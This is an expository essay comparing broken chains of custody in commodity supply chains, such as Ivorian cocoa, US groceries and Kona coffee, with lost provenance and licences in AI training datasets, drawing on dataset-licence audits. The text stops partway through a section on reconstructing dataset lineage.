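# Broken chains of custody in commodity trade and in AI training data

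## What is a chain of custody, and what has it to do with training data?

A chain of custody is the record of the parties that held a good, in order, from its origin to its final use. Traders in food, timber and minerals keep such records because buyers often pay for facts about a product that inspecting it will not reveal. AI developers now make similar claims about training data, the text, images and other material from which a model learns. That material also passes through many parties before it reaches the developers.

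The Swiss chocolate maker Lindt & Sprüngli is gradually putting the seal of the Rainforest Alliance, a non-profit that certifies farms, on its permanent products, according to Kennedy's Confection (*Lindt & Sprüngli now sources 100% of its cocoa as Rainforest Alliance certified*). Similarly, a company that sells an image generator may describe its model as "trained on licensed data". Customers can't find out whether either claim is true by tasting the chocolate or trying the generator.

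Economists call this sort of property a credence attribute, meaning that the buyer has to rely on records or trust. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Traceability in the U.S. Food Supply* gives the example of whether a food producer used genetic engineering, which a laboratory can sometimes determine. But the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) separates a product's characteristics from those of its production, and its *Chain of custody* (2020) lists the absence of child labour among the production characteristics that normally leave no mark on the product. Permission to use data belongs in the same class, because a licensed photograph and an unlicensed copy of it can be identical files. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that nobody can discover by querying a model whether its developer obtained consent from the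 people in the data or accurately reported its data workers' pay.

Both claims therefore need a record, though a record alone won't make them true. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, traceability systems verify credence attributes but do not create them. Someone still has to visit the farm or read the contract, and check exactly what the claim covers. The chocolate maker Kinnerton explains in *Responsible cocoa sourcing* that certified cocoa might not end up in every bar that carries the claim, because the claim rests on matching the volume bought to the volume used. "Licensed" is at least as vague, since it could mean that the developer paid the photographers or that it paid a vendor who had no right to sell the photos.

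### Custody, lots and the direction of a search

The phrase "chain of custody" is probably most familiar from criminal evidence. *Chain Of Custody*, an entry in a forensic lexicon from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a chronological record of an item's transfer, handling and storage, from collection to final return or disposal. A shirt sealed in an evidence bag should be the same shirt when it comes out in court. Goods in trade change along the way, as when cocoa beans are made into cocoa butter, so ISO defines custody in terms of inputs, outputs and the information attached to them at each step of the supply chain. Training data is more like the beans than the shirt, because it also changes along the way.

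An intermediary is any party between the original producer and the final user that collects, mixes, alters or resells. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) sorts the parties that handle data into creators, hosts, aggregators and users. A photographer who posts a picture is a creator, and the photo-sharing site is a host. A research group that compiles a list of links to pictures is an aggregator, and the developer who trains a model on them is a user. When one laboratory takes, labels and publishes its own photographs, it fills the first three roles, and everybody knows where the data came from. In web-scale collections, different parties fill these roles. Unlike a cocoa farmer, who knows that he sold his beans, the creators and hosts may not know that anyone has included their work, let alone have agreed to it.

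Data also differs from physical commodities in that it can be copied. A sack of cocoa leaves the seller's store when the buyer takes it, but data is often duplicated when it is transferred, as *Data Supply Chains*, a workshop primer from Data & Society, points out. Having custody of data therefore means holding a copy of it. Several parties can hold copies at the same time, and the chain can branch at every transfer.

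Custody records attach to lots. A lot is a quantity of goods that a firm handles as one unit under one identifier. According to *System Integration and Certification. The Market Demand for Clarity and Transparency* (Bodria, 2003), the purpose of a lot is to let a firm that finds a problem isolate every unit that went through the same process. *The components of a food traceability system* (Olsen and Borit, 2018) adds that a working traceability system has to identify the units, document each time they are split or joined, and record their attributes.

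To show what happens without distinct identifiers, they imagine two trucks, one red and one green, that carry boxes with identical codes to the same store. The cooling fails in the red truck. Once the drivers have unloaded, nobody can tell which boxes got warm, and the red truck's driver could not have recorded the fault against his own boxes because the green truck's boxes had the same codes. The same could happen with data if two vendors deliver text, an engineer merges the files into one folder, and a year later it emerges that one vendor had no permission to sell.

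For data, the natural lot is a fixed version of a dataset, a set of files that nobody alters once it has a name. A list of web addresses does not qualify, because the pages behind them change or disappear. Olsen and Borit note a trade-off in lot size, since small lots require more record-keeping and separation but leave less to recall.

With lots in place, an investigator can trace a product back to its sources or track a source forward to everything made from it. A food recall needs both. Sheh and Geappen describe how the maker of a contaminated product looks up the batches of its ingredients and informs the supplier, who then warns the other manufacturers that received the same batch. An illustrator who wants to know whether her drawings went into a model needs tracing, while a publisher who finds a pirated collection of its books and wants to know which models were trained on it needs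 tracking. A party may be able to do only one of these. A developer that keeps a list of its datasets can trace a model's sources as far as the list goes, but a site that offers a dataset for anonymous download cannot track it.

### How a foundation model gets its data

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. The models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. All the data a model trains on is its corpus, and for most foundation models the corpus begins with the web. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of where the two fields meet, calls web crawling perhaps the most common source of data for AI and also covers the brokers who buy and resell data.

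A crawler is a program that downloads a web page and follows its links to other pages. Most of what it downloads is unusable as it stands. Other programs strip out menus and advertisements, and filters remove spam, unwanted languages and text that scores badly on some measure of quality. Another step removes duplicates, since the same article may appear on dozens of sites. The remaining text can still be enormous. FineWeb, a public dataset of filtered web text, contains 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 44 terabytes, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026).

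Even this early stage can damage a record of custody. Suppose a newspaper's article appears on its own site and on twenty sites that copied it. The program that removes duplicates keeps one version, and unless someone has designed it to prefer the original, it may keep one of the copies. The corpus then contains the article under the copying site's address instead of the newspaper's.

Then, in pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in the corpus. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model does not store the text as documents that anyone could look up. Hohensinner and colleagues write that the weights do not by default link back to the data that shaped them, so a user who has only the model has no list of sources.

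Pre-training yields a model that can continue a text. To turn it into a useful assistant, developers post-train it on smaller, more specialised datasets of questions with good answers, people's ratings of competing answers, and problems with solutions that a program can check. Paid annotators write some of this material, vendors sell some, and other models generate a growing share. If a developer trains a new model on text from an older one, whatever the older model absorbed, including proprietary material, may pass into the new one. Hohensinner and colleagues describe the result as a second layer of unknown sources. This seems right, because even a complete record of the generated text would show only that it came from the older model, not what that model was trained on.

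Provenance and lineage are different kinds of record, though people often use the names interchangeably. Provenance is the record of where data came from, including who made it, who held it, and what rights were attached. Lineage is the record of which datasets were derived from which others, and by what steps. A team can have one without the other. An engineering team might log every filter it ran, with dates and program versions, on a corpus whose first entry reads "downloaded from a hosting site". It would have excellent lineage from that point on but almost no provenance. Another team might hold a signed contract for a publisher's archive, then cut the archive up and mix it with other text without taking notes. The claim "trained on licensed data" needs both kinds of record, because provenance shows that the developer had a licence for certain files, and lineage shows that those files,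 and no unlicensed ones, went into the model.

### Earlier uses of the comparison

The idea of treating data like a traded good is older than today's foundation models. In *Transparency and reliability in the data supply chain* (2013), the computer scientist Paul Groth observed that data has no equivalent of coffee's fair trade certificate, and he argued that standards for recording provenance were leading toward "fair trade" data. At the time, Groth co-chaired a working group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. The group had just published PROV, a common vocabulary for describing where information came from. Groth told an interviewer in W3C's *Paul Groth and Luc Moreau on Provenance* (2013) that provenance is a foundation for judgements of trust, but not all that one would need. His co-chair Luc Moreau added that people sometimes have to reconstruct provenance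 because nobody recorded it at the right time, which can be very tedious.

A certificate lets the buyer rely on someone else's tracing, which a vocabulary for records can't do alone. In an example from Sheh and Geappen, a consumer who wants organic ice cream does not trace the pesticide on the hay that fed the cow. She relies on the label, which is useful only if somebody else has checked. Groth's comparison therefore requires both a record and a trusted party to vouch for it, and PROV supplied a format for the record.

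In *Defining the Collective Intelligence Supply Chain* (2018), Barclay, Preece and Taylor took up Groth's proposal and applied the farm-to-fork model to data from crowd workers, who label images or do other small tasks online. They wanted the record to cover two more credence attributes, the workers' qualifications and whether the workers had been treated fairly. Barclay, Preece and colleagues made the comparison much more exact in *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (2019), which started from a definition by Opara, a researcher on agriculture and food. Opara defined traceability as collecting, documenting, maintaining and applying information about all the processes in a supply chain, so as to guarantee a product's origin, location and life history and to help manage a crisis when safety or quality fails. They thought this definition fit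 data without any change, but they adapted Opara's list of what a food system should trace. They kept products, processes, inputs and measurements, replaced diseases and pests with errors and corrupt data, and dropped genetic traceability.

They also borrowed a distinction from manufacturing. A bill of materials lists the types of component a product needs, such as six bolts of a certain size. A bill of lots identifies the actual components in one product, including the batch the six bolts came from. If a batch of bolts proves faulty, the bill of materials shows only that the product contains bolts of that kind, not whether they came from that batch.

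The worked example is a system that judges whether traffic in London is congested. Its builders took still images from Transport for London's cameras under an open licence. They cropped out the logos, flipped and duplicated some images to enlarge the set, had people label each scene as congested or not, and trained a model on the result. The bill of materials lists the parts in general terms, as road images, labels, a trained model and a live photograph. Each time the system runs, it produces a new bill of lots, which records the model's version and a reference to a stored copy of the live photograph, for example one of Hyde Park Corner. The model has its own bill of lots, which records the archive of images and the people who prepared them. An investigator can trace a doubtful verdict about Hyde Park Corner back to the labellers, or track a careless labeller's work forward to every verdict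 that depended on it.

The example also shows how a licence gets lost. The work produces a modified set of images, a set of labels and a trained model, and someone could reuse or sell any of them separately. Transport for London's terms for the original pictures may still apply, but they can easily become "detached" from the new product, as Barclay and colleagues put it. Their remedy is to attach the licence to the bill, so that it stays with each derived dataset.

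The architecture shows that it makes sense to ask for a bill of lots for data, but not how to write one after the data has been collected. The traffic system had a few known suppliers, and its designers could decide what to record before they collected anything. A web corpus has an unknown number of creators, and much of the copying took place before anyone thought of keeping a bill.

Software engineers have since put part of this idea into practice. Sheh and Geappen report that SPDX and CycloneDX, two established formats for listing software components, have added fields for training datasets, their provenance and their licences. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes bills of materials that tie a dataset's identifier to the data cryptographically, without publishing the data. Despite the name, a bill whose entries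 identify exact versions is closer to a bill of lots. The entries don't yet form a chain, however. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) finds that the documents in use describe single models or datasets without connecting them to one another, and that model providers have commercial and legal reasons to leave them unconnected.

The literature has shown that the vocabulary of custody fits training data, but two questions remain. Does training data lose its record of custody at the same kinds of step as commodities do, and for the same reasons? And which remedies from commodity trade, such as lot numbers, laboratory tests, audits and import law, would still work on a good that anyone can copy and that leaves no list of ingredients in the finished model? The second question needs its own answer, because a remedy that works for commodities may not work for data even if both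 lose their records in the same way.

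## How do commodities lose track of their growers?

Côte d'Ivoire produces more cocoa than any other country, and studies of its trade show that a farmer's name usually goes missing at the first sale or immediately after it.

### From the farm to the port

About 1.2 million small farmers grow cocoa, most of them on plots of 1.5 to 5 hectares, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Assessing Labor Abuses in Cocoa Supply Chains* (2026). After harvest, the beans must ferment and dry, often at the farmer's house. Beans from several plots tend to get mixed at this stage because buyers want a certain quantity or quality.

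The farmer can then sell in several ways. *Technical Brief on Cocoa Traceability in West and Central Africa* (Stoop, Ramanan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of village collector. A *délégué* has ties to a particular cooperative, while a *pisteur* is a free agent who buys from farmers and sells to cooperatives or buying centres. Some pisteurs sell to larger local buyers called *traitants*, many of whom work without a licence. Farmers near a cooperative can also deliver to it themselves. These arrangements are informal and rarely exclusive. One farmer may split a single plot's harvest among several buyers and belong to several cooperatives, and a farmer who needs money at once may prefer a trader with cash to a cooperative still waiting for its customers to pay.

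The official record begins only after collectors have combined beans from several farms. Cooperatives and registered traders then enter their bags in a government system called SICOPS, which lets the authorities follow cocoa from one registered holder to the next but does not register farms.

A grower's name can be lost whether or not anyone wrote it down. A pisteur who pays cash for a sack may never record the seller. A cooperative does keep a register of its members, but it pools their beans and sells them under its own name, so nothing connects a given bag to a given member.

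Private traders have set up their own cooperatives, known in the trade as "paper cooperatives", to get better prices and certification, so knowing a cooperative's name doesn't always help identify the growers. An industry expert interviewed by Department of Labor researchers described one as "just one guy that has a cooperative license".

Exporters buy from cooperatives and traitants, and warehouses at the port may mix the beans again to meet a customer's specification. Grinders then turn beans from hundreds of thousands of farmers into cocoa paste, butter and powder. The farmers' names have already been lost by this stage, but the later mixing can also remove the cooperative's name.

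### How much of the cocoa can anyone trace?

Trase, a research initiative that maps trade in farm commodities, has estimated how much Ivorian cocoa an outsider can trace. Its researchers don't physically follow the beans. *Transparency, traceability and deforestation in the Ivorian cocoa supply chain* (Renier, Vandromme and colleagues, 2023) explains how they made the estimate for 2019 exports.

The researchers started with shipment data, which gave the tonnage that each of 73 trading companies exported. They then used a public map from the campaign group Mighty Earth to look up the cooperatives that each company had named as suppliers. The map covered 4,451 cooperatives and gave known buyers for 710 of them. To estimate how much a cooperative could supply, they multiplied its number of farmers by a typical farmer's output, taken from a survey of 441 farms. If a company exported more than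 its named cooperatives could have supplied, they counted the rest as indirect, meaning that it came through other local intermediaries. Forty-three companies named no suppliers, so the researchers classed their exports as unknown.

Renier and colleagues point out that the estimate for traced cocoa is an upper bound, because it assumes that every farmer sells the whole crop to one company. Farmers often don't, so the true share is probably lower.

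Trase's *Côte d’Ivoire cocoa exports and deforestation*, which appeared in May 2026, gives the figures for 2024.

| | 2019 exports | 2024 exports |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable to cooperatives | 43.6% | 48% |
| Sourced indirectly | 23.9% | 34% |
| Supplier undisclosed | 32.4% | 18% |
| Total exported | 2.01 million tonnes | 1.54 million tonnes |

The traceable share rose by four or five points, which Trase attributes partly to better methods for locating cooperatives. The traceable tonnage fell from about 875,000 to about 741,000 because the country exported much less cocoa. The larger change is within the untraced part, where the undisclosed share shrank and the indirect share grew, possibly because more traders now name their suppliers. When a trader starts naming its suppliers, its cocoa leaves the undisclosed row, but any cocoa that the named cooperatives can't account for moves to the indirect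 row and is no easier to trace.

Traders vary widely in how much cocoa they buy directly from cooperatives. In 2024 Barry Callebaut bought 86% of its Ivorian cocoa this way, and Sucden 19%. ECOM's indirect share was 25% in 2019, the lowest among traders that disclosed their suppliers, and 61% in 2024. The two studies used different methods, so it is hard to tell how much of that difference reflects a change in ECOM's buying.

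"Traceable" here means traceable to a cooperative (or, for small volumes, to a licensed buyer), not to a farm. Renier and colleagues looked at seven traders that had published how many farms they had mapped. The total was 343,207, or 69% of the farms that supplied these traders through cooperatives. The share drops to 40% when the farms behind their indirect purchases are included. Because the seven traders handled only about half of the country's exports, the mapped farms accounted for 22% of Ivorian cocoa.

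A company can publish a high traceability percentage that is accurate but misleading. In an example from the Department of Labor's report, a firm announces that 80% of its cocoa is traceable to the farm, but the figure covers only direct purchases, which make up 40% of what it buys. The traceable share of all its cocoa is then 32%. Trase cites an industry figure of 82% traceable to the plot in 2023, which also covers only what the participating companies bought directly.

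A map of a farm shows that it exists and supplies a certain cooperative, but once the cooperative has pooled its members' beans, the map can't show which bag holds that farm's crop. The maps also have errors. Cargill has acknowledged that between 6% and 22% of the mapped farmers in its system have duplicate or overlapping plots. And because each company runs its own database, a farmer who sells to three companies may have three identification codes, so nobody can add up his sales and compare them with what his land could yield. The companies say that sharing the data would expose confidential business information. These gaps have become more pressing because the EU's deforestation law requires traders to know the plot where the beans were grown.

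### Forty groceries

In the cocoa trade, the official record never included the farm. American food firms in the 2000s were legally required to keep records, but an official test found that these often failed too.

From 2005 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required most firms that handled food to record who supplied, received and transported each product. Investigators from the US health department's Office of Inspector General tried to use those records for *Traceability in the Food Supply Chain* (2009). They chose ten ordinary products: bottled water, ice, milk, eggs, yogurt, flour, oatmeal, tomatoes, bagged leaf vegetables and fruit juice. They bought each one in New York, Chicago, San Francisco and Washington, for a total of 40 purchases.

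The investigators described each item to the shop, including anything printed on the package, and asked who had supplied it, who had delivered it, when, and in what quantity. They asked the supplier the same questions, then the supplier's supplier, until they reached a farm, the US border or a firm that didn't answer. They contacted 220 businesses in all, including 84 farms.

An item counted as fully traced if every firm could give information specific to that item or its lot, and if no more than ten farms had contributed to the lot. The five items that met this standard were three cartons of eggs, a container of yogurt and a bottle of water. The eggs were easy to trace because only a farm and a shop had handled them. The yogurt had passed through four firms and came from four farms, so a longer chain could also be traced.

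For 31 items, the investigators could name only the firms that had probably handled them. Most firms in these chains couldn't match the item to a delivery, so they gave a range of deliveries that might have included it. For one bag of flour, a storage firm had to list every farm that had brought in wheat during the previous harvest season. Such a list can include farms that didn't contribute to the product and omit some that did. For the last four items (a tomato, a bag of ice, a bottle of juice and a bottle of water), at least one firm gave no information about possible sources.

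Lot numbers were the information most often missing from the records. The rules required only processors, packers and manufacturers to record them, and only where lots existed. Two of the 38 such firms interviewed put lot codes on their products but did not record them, and an ice manufacturer did not divide its output into lots. Further along the chain, 30 of 44 distributors, wholesalers and storage firms kept no lot information, nor did any of the 21 retailers. This was legal, but it meant that a lot number from the factory could be lost at the first warehouse. Six of the 40 items had no lot number when the investigators bought them. For instance, packers had labelled the cases for some of the tomatoes, but the shops couldn't link a tomato to its case.

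Mixing was the other obstacle. Of the 37 facilities that received raw products straight from farms, 15 combined the output of more than ten farms, and almost half of those 15 combined the output of 100 or more. Levinson (2009), the inspector general, told a House subcommittee that one batch of flour contained wheat from more than 100 farms. Perfect lot numbers would not have solved this, because a lot number identifies the whole batch and can't show which farm each part came from.

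Seventy of the 118 firms subject to the rules (59%) also could not supply all the contact details the FDA required. Details were incomplete for sources at 20% of firms and for recipients at 52%, so an investigator would have found it harder to track a bad ingredient forward to the shops than to trace a product back. A quarter of the managers who answered the question did not know that the rules existed.

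These results are dated, since the interviews took place in 2007 and the president signed a new food safety law in January 2011. The inspector general's office also cautioned that the 40 items did not represent the whole food supply, so "5 in 40" was not a rate for American food even in 2007. The test is still useful for showing the kinds of failure that occurred.

### Why firms mix, and when they keep a name

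Handlers often have good reason to mix commodities from different growers. *Food Traceability* (2004), an article in the USDA economists' magazine *Amber Waves*, describes how this happens at a grain elevator, the facility where farmers deliver their grain. The elevator's staff clean each delivery and sort it by variety and by qualities such as protein content. Then they blend deliveries into a uniform product that meets the buyer's standard. Blending means they can't keep each farm's grain separate, but a miller who needs wheat of a certain grade can use the blend without knowing who grew it.

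Keeping goods apart also costs money. Trucks and storage may stand partly empty, and a factory may have to stop and clean its production line between batches, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. The agency's economists conclude that firms record a fact about a product only when doing so brings in more than it costs. Cocoa buyers seem to behave the same way. According to the Department of Labor's report, Ghana's licensed buying companies can pay to have beans kept separate but rarely do.

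An apple packing house keeps track of who grew which apples for as long as it needs to work out what it owes each grower. It pays by the type, size and grade of the fruit, which it knows only after sorting, so it keeps each grower's apples separate on the packing line. Afterwards it may load several growers' apples onto one truck, because a full truck is cheaper to run.

A pisteur pays the cocoa farmer on the spot, at a price the government is supposed to fix, and then has no further use for the farmer's name. This may explain much of why buyers lose track of cocoa growers. Stoop and colleagues report that most company systems do little to track payments, and that the rest mainly track premiums, the extra money certified farmers receive. That fits the explanation, since a premium gives companies a reason to record who grew the beans.

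The USDA's economists saw the patchiness of American food records as a sign of efficiency, because each firm had weighed its own costs and benefits. They did acknowledge that a firm's benefits can differ from the public's, and the grocery test suggests that the difference was large for food safety. A grain elevator can trade wheat knowing only its grade, but an investigator with a contaminated bag of flour needs to know which farms the wheat came from. The manager of one grain storage facility estimated that contamination from a single farm would put millions of bags at risk, and shops, bakers and customers would bear much of the cost.

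The value of a record also depends on the claim a seller wants to make. A firm needs records going back only to the processing plant to sell coffee as decaffeinated, but back to the field to sell it as shade-grown.

### More Kona than Kona grows

A seller can also claim an origin without having the field records needed to support it. Kona is a district on the Big Island of Hawaii whose coffee fetches a high price. In 2019 its growers sued a group of large retailers and coffee suppliers in federal court in Seattle. They argued in their complaint, posted by the law firm Faruqi & Faruqi, that only coffee grown in the district can truthfully be called Kona.

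The growers' main evidence was that far more coffee was sold as Kona than the district produced. They put its output at 2.7 million pounds a year and sales under its name at more than 20 million, according to *Judge Grants Preliminary Approval to Settlement in Kona Coffee Class Action* (2022), an account by Lieff Cabraser, the firm that represented them. If both figures are right, coffee sold as "Kona" was on average less than 14% Kona.

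That doesn't prove that any particular bag was mislabelled. Hawaii allowed sellers to call a mixture a "Kona blend" if it held at least 10% Kona and the package gave the percentage, according to Modern Farmer's *Kona Coffee Growers Sue Walmart, Amazon, Costco, and More* (2019). At 10%, the district's crop would make 27 million pounds of blend, so in principle sellers could have reached the growers' total without breaking Hawaii's rule. But the state could not apply the rule to coffee sold elsewhere, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Counterfeit coffee?* (2021) notes, and there was no federal minimum. An earlier case, settled in 2013, concerned a "Kona blend" with no Kona in it. The suppliers argued that no law stopped them from using the name outside Hawaii, Insurance Journal (2019) reported.

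So the growers had good reason to think that much of the coffee was not what buyers thought it was, but they could not tell from the total which bags were mislabeled. The trade magazine STiR quotes them as writing that the problem had always been "determining what was actually in a particular bag". They turned to chemical tests of the beans. They said the extra supply was also pushing down the price of real Kona, so honest growers were losing money because of the missing records.

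The case ended in settlements, and by October 2023 defendants had agreed to pay the growers $41 million in cash and change their labels, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Kona Coffee Advertising Fraud Class Action*. Under terms that 11 companies had accepted by 2021, packages must state the share of Kona beans, and blends below Hawaii's minimum can't use the Kona name. The settling companies denied liability, according to the settlement notice on the Kona Coffee Farmers Association's *Kona Coffee Farmers Settlement* page. The production and sales figures therefore come from the growers, not from a court's findings.

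Similarly, the Department of Labor's report finds that some Ivorian farmers declare more certified cocoa than their plots could produce. This suggests that they add beans from other farms to collect the premium. An auditor might catch this by comparing sales with capacity. Smuggled cocoa with genuine papers is harder to catch. Smugglers take up to 80,000 tonnes a year from the Democratic Republic of the Congo into Uganda, where it receives Ugandan certificates of origin that any buyer who checks will find in order.

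Four causes recur in these cases, and some of the losses are easier to repair than others:

- Many small producers each sell too little for a buyer to find a separate record worthwhile. A government can still count them, and by late 2020 an Ivorian census had recorded over 900,000 cocoa growers, but a list of growers doesn't show whose beans are in which bag.
- Buyers mix goods because a uniform grade is worth more to them than a grower's name. Nobody can sort the beans back out by farm.
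- Goods change hands without a record, or with a record that leaves out the lot. An investigator may be able to narrow down the possible sources afterwards, as happened with 31 of the 40 groceries, but usually can't settle on one.
- Some traders know whom they bought from and don't disclose it. They could repair this by publishing a list they already have, though for cocoa it would mostly name cooperatives and other middlemen, not farms.

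## How do public datasets lose track of their sources?

Anyone can download thousands of training datasets. Many are on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, and some also have a page on GitHub, where programmers publish code. Since 2023, several research teams have checked how much people who download these datasets can learn about where the data came from.

Most of this research covers post-training datasets. Their makers usually describe them on a web page or in a paper, so these datasets should be more likely than other training data to have good records of origin.

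### Licences their authors did not choose

A licence sets out how other people may use a work. It's convenient to trace through a chain of datasets because the author chooses it at the start and a faithful copy should keep it. If a copy's licence differs from the author's, somebody lost or changed it along the way.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers, traced dataset licences in two audits. The earlier one, reported in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covered 44 popular collections containing 1,858 text datasets. For each dataset, an annotator gathered every licence found on GitHub, on Hugging Face, in the paper and in a few other places. The annotator then looked for one that the authors had given to the data itself, since a licence on a project page often covers only the code. Finally, the annotator noted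 whether the licence allowed commercial use, required credit, or required new versions to carry the same terms.

GitHub and Hugging Face listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets. Of the Hugging Face licences the team analysed, 66% were in a different use category from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one. A company could have downloaded a dataset marked for commercial use when its author had released it only for research.

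The team cut the share of datasets without a licence from over 72% to 30% by searching manually. For many datasets, the author had chosen a licence but it was missing from the hosting page. A licence lost this way is easier to recover than the name of a cocoa farmer that the village collector never wrote down. The annotators found no licence for the remaining 30%, and probably only the datasets' authors could supply one.

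Even a correctly copied licence may not be valid, because the dataset's author may have had no right to grant it. Mahari and colleagues observe that most developers seem to assume they alone own the datasets they make, although much of the text comes from other people or from models. They give the example of the model WizardCoder. Its makers licensed it for commercial use after training it on output from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms did not allow for that purpose.

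The group's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), compared the licences of 3,916 datasets with the terms of their original sources. Annotators traced each dataset back to those sources, sometimes through several code repositories, websites and papers. Measured by quantity, 21% of the text, 26% of the speech and 33% of the video had a licence that ruled out commercial use. But at least one source had a non-commercial restriction for 99.8% of the text, 78% of the speech and 99% of the video.

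For text, the restriction often came from a company whose model generated the material and whose terms forbid using it to build a competitor. For speech and video, it often came from the websites and social media platforms where the recordings appeared. These percentages probably overstate the problem, because a single restricted source is enough to count a whole dataset as restricted, and some of the terms may not be enforceable. Still, someone who reads only the dataset's own licence will often miss a restriction set by one of its sources.

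The audit also found that among datasets generated by a model, the most common entry for the model was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15%. OpenAI has used that name for many different models, so the entry doesn't show which one generated the data, much like a shipping record that lists the supplier but no lot number.

### What survives each handover

In 2026 a team based at Queen's University in Canada published two audits that followed licences further, from datasets to the models trained on them and then to applications (GitHub programs that load one of those models).

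The team linked models to datasets using what each model's publisher had declared on Hugging Face. Of the 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025, only 136,890 (7.1%) had a declared training dataset, so the chain of custody was already broken for the other 93%. The results describe only the publishers who filled in that field. Nobody knows whether they handle licences better or worse than the rest, though it would be a little surprising if they were more careless.

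Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, assembled 124,278 chains, each with one dataset, one model and one application. They selected the 28,724 in which all three had a permissive licence (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). A permissive licence lets people do almost anything with a work if they pass on the licence text and the notice naming the copyright holder. That notice is the closest thing these chains have to a grower's name on a sack. The team used a standard scanning program to look for the licence text and the notice.

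| | Number checked | Full licence text | Licence text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

The scan covered only files whose names suggested they might contain a licence. In a test on 1,089 repositories, this shortcut missed every licence in about 6% of them, far too few to explain the gap between datasets and applications.

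The design of the two websites probably explains more of it. GitHub shows a project as a list of files, and programmers have long included the licence as one of them. On Hugging Face, publishers usually just state the licence on the description page. A publisher who enters "MIT" has labelled the dataset without including the licence text or saying who owns the data. Large organisations do this too. The team looked at 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face and found both the licence text and the copyright notice in seven.

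The team also checked whether the notice reached the next party for the few datasets and models with complete paperwork. It did in 16 of 58 handovers from a dataset to a model (28%) and in 121 of 2,104 from a model to an application (6%). The search would have missed reworded credits, and 58 handovers is a small sample. But the 6% is based on over 2,000 handovers, and rewording seems unlikely to explain most of the loss.

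A user may care less about the notice than about what the licence forbids. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, therefore sorted licences into categories by the obligations they impose and checked whether each category survived. Besides permissive licences, three categories matter most here:

- **Sharealike** licences require anyone who adapts the work to release the result on the same terms.
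- **Copyleft** licences come from software and are stricter, since the entire derived work must carry the same terms.
- **Machine-learning licences** restrict what people may do with a model or dataset, for instance by prohibiting surveillance.

The team traced 232,270 chains and found that 62.3% included at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence. When a work has no licence, its owner keeps all rights by default. Yet in 88.8% of the chains that started with an unlicensed dataset, the model trained on it had a licence. One such model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has a permissive licence, and 1,656 applications use it. Its publisher declares 21 training datasets, of which nine have no licence and three have sharealike terms.

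The top tenth of unlicensed datasets produced 89.5% of the handovers in which a licence appeared where there had been none. ImageNet-1K, a set of labelled photographs, was used in 243 of the models, 208 of which have a licence. Clearing up the rights to a few dozen datasets would in principle help thousands of applications, but it might not be easy, since the makers of ImageNet did not take the photographs.

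In 87,639 chains, all three parties had declared a licence. The team counted how often the category stayed the same at each step.

| Licence category | Kept from dataset to model | Kept from model to application |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning licences | 55.8% | 4.2% |
| Copyleft | 0.9% | 39.0% |
| All categories together | 65.4% | 86.4% |

The bottom row shows high survival only because most of the licences are permissive, and 95.1% of those stayed permissive from dataset to application. In every category with heavier obligations, fewer than 7% survived. Sharealike terms survived in 739 of 15,678 chains. When a restrictive licence disappeared, a permissive one usually replaced it. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that developers know how to publish permissive software and fall back on it when they meet terms they can't satisfy.

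The audit's 4.2% figure for machine-learning licences describes labels, not whether programmers met their legal duties. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a machine-learning licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that use it and have a known licence don't carry a licence in that category. This doesn't mean their programmers broke the rules, because an application's licence normally describes the programmer's own code, and a programmer can obey StarCoder's restrictions without repeating them there. It is even less clear whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. Still, somebody who reads only the application's licence would almost never learn that the model came with restrictions.

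A licence label gives the terms of use but not the parties that held the data, so it is not a record of custody. It can also be false from the start. Jewitt and colleagues describe Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, which circulated under an MIT licence although the rights holders had granted no permission. If every later user had kept that label, the audit would have counted the licence as perfectly preserved. A buyer of smuggled Congolese cocoa with genuine Ugandan certificates faces much the same problem.

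### Rebuilding the family tree

To find out who held the data, an investigator needs to know which datasets went into which others. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct this for post-training data. They traced 83 popular datasets for mathematics, code, science and general use back to their sources, the sources of those sources, and so on. The resulting graph has 430 datasets and 971 links, each representing one dataset's contribution to another.

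No person could comfortably read that much documentation, so the team had language models do most of the reading. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program confirms that the dataset is on Hugging Face and that its makers released it after 2020.
2. A language model reads the dataset's description page and looks for links to papers, code repositories and blog posts. Other models fetch these and remove irrelevant material.
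3. More models read what is left and list the datasets that the makers actually used, leaving out any that they only mentioned or used for testing. For each source, they record how the makers used it, which passage supports the claim, and how confident they are.
4. Another model merges the lists and matches informal names to exact Hugging Face identifiers. It deletes impossible links, such as a source that is newer than the dataset supposedly made from it, and people review the doubtful ones. Each source then goes back to the first step.

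The search along a branch stops when it reaches a dataset with no identifiable sources or one from before 2020.

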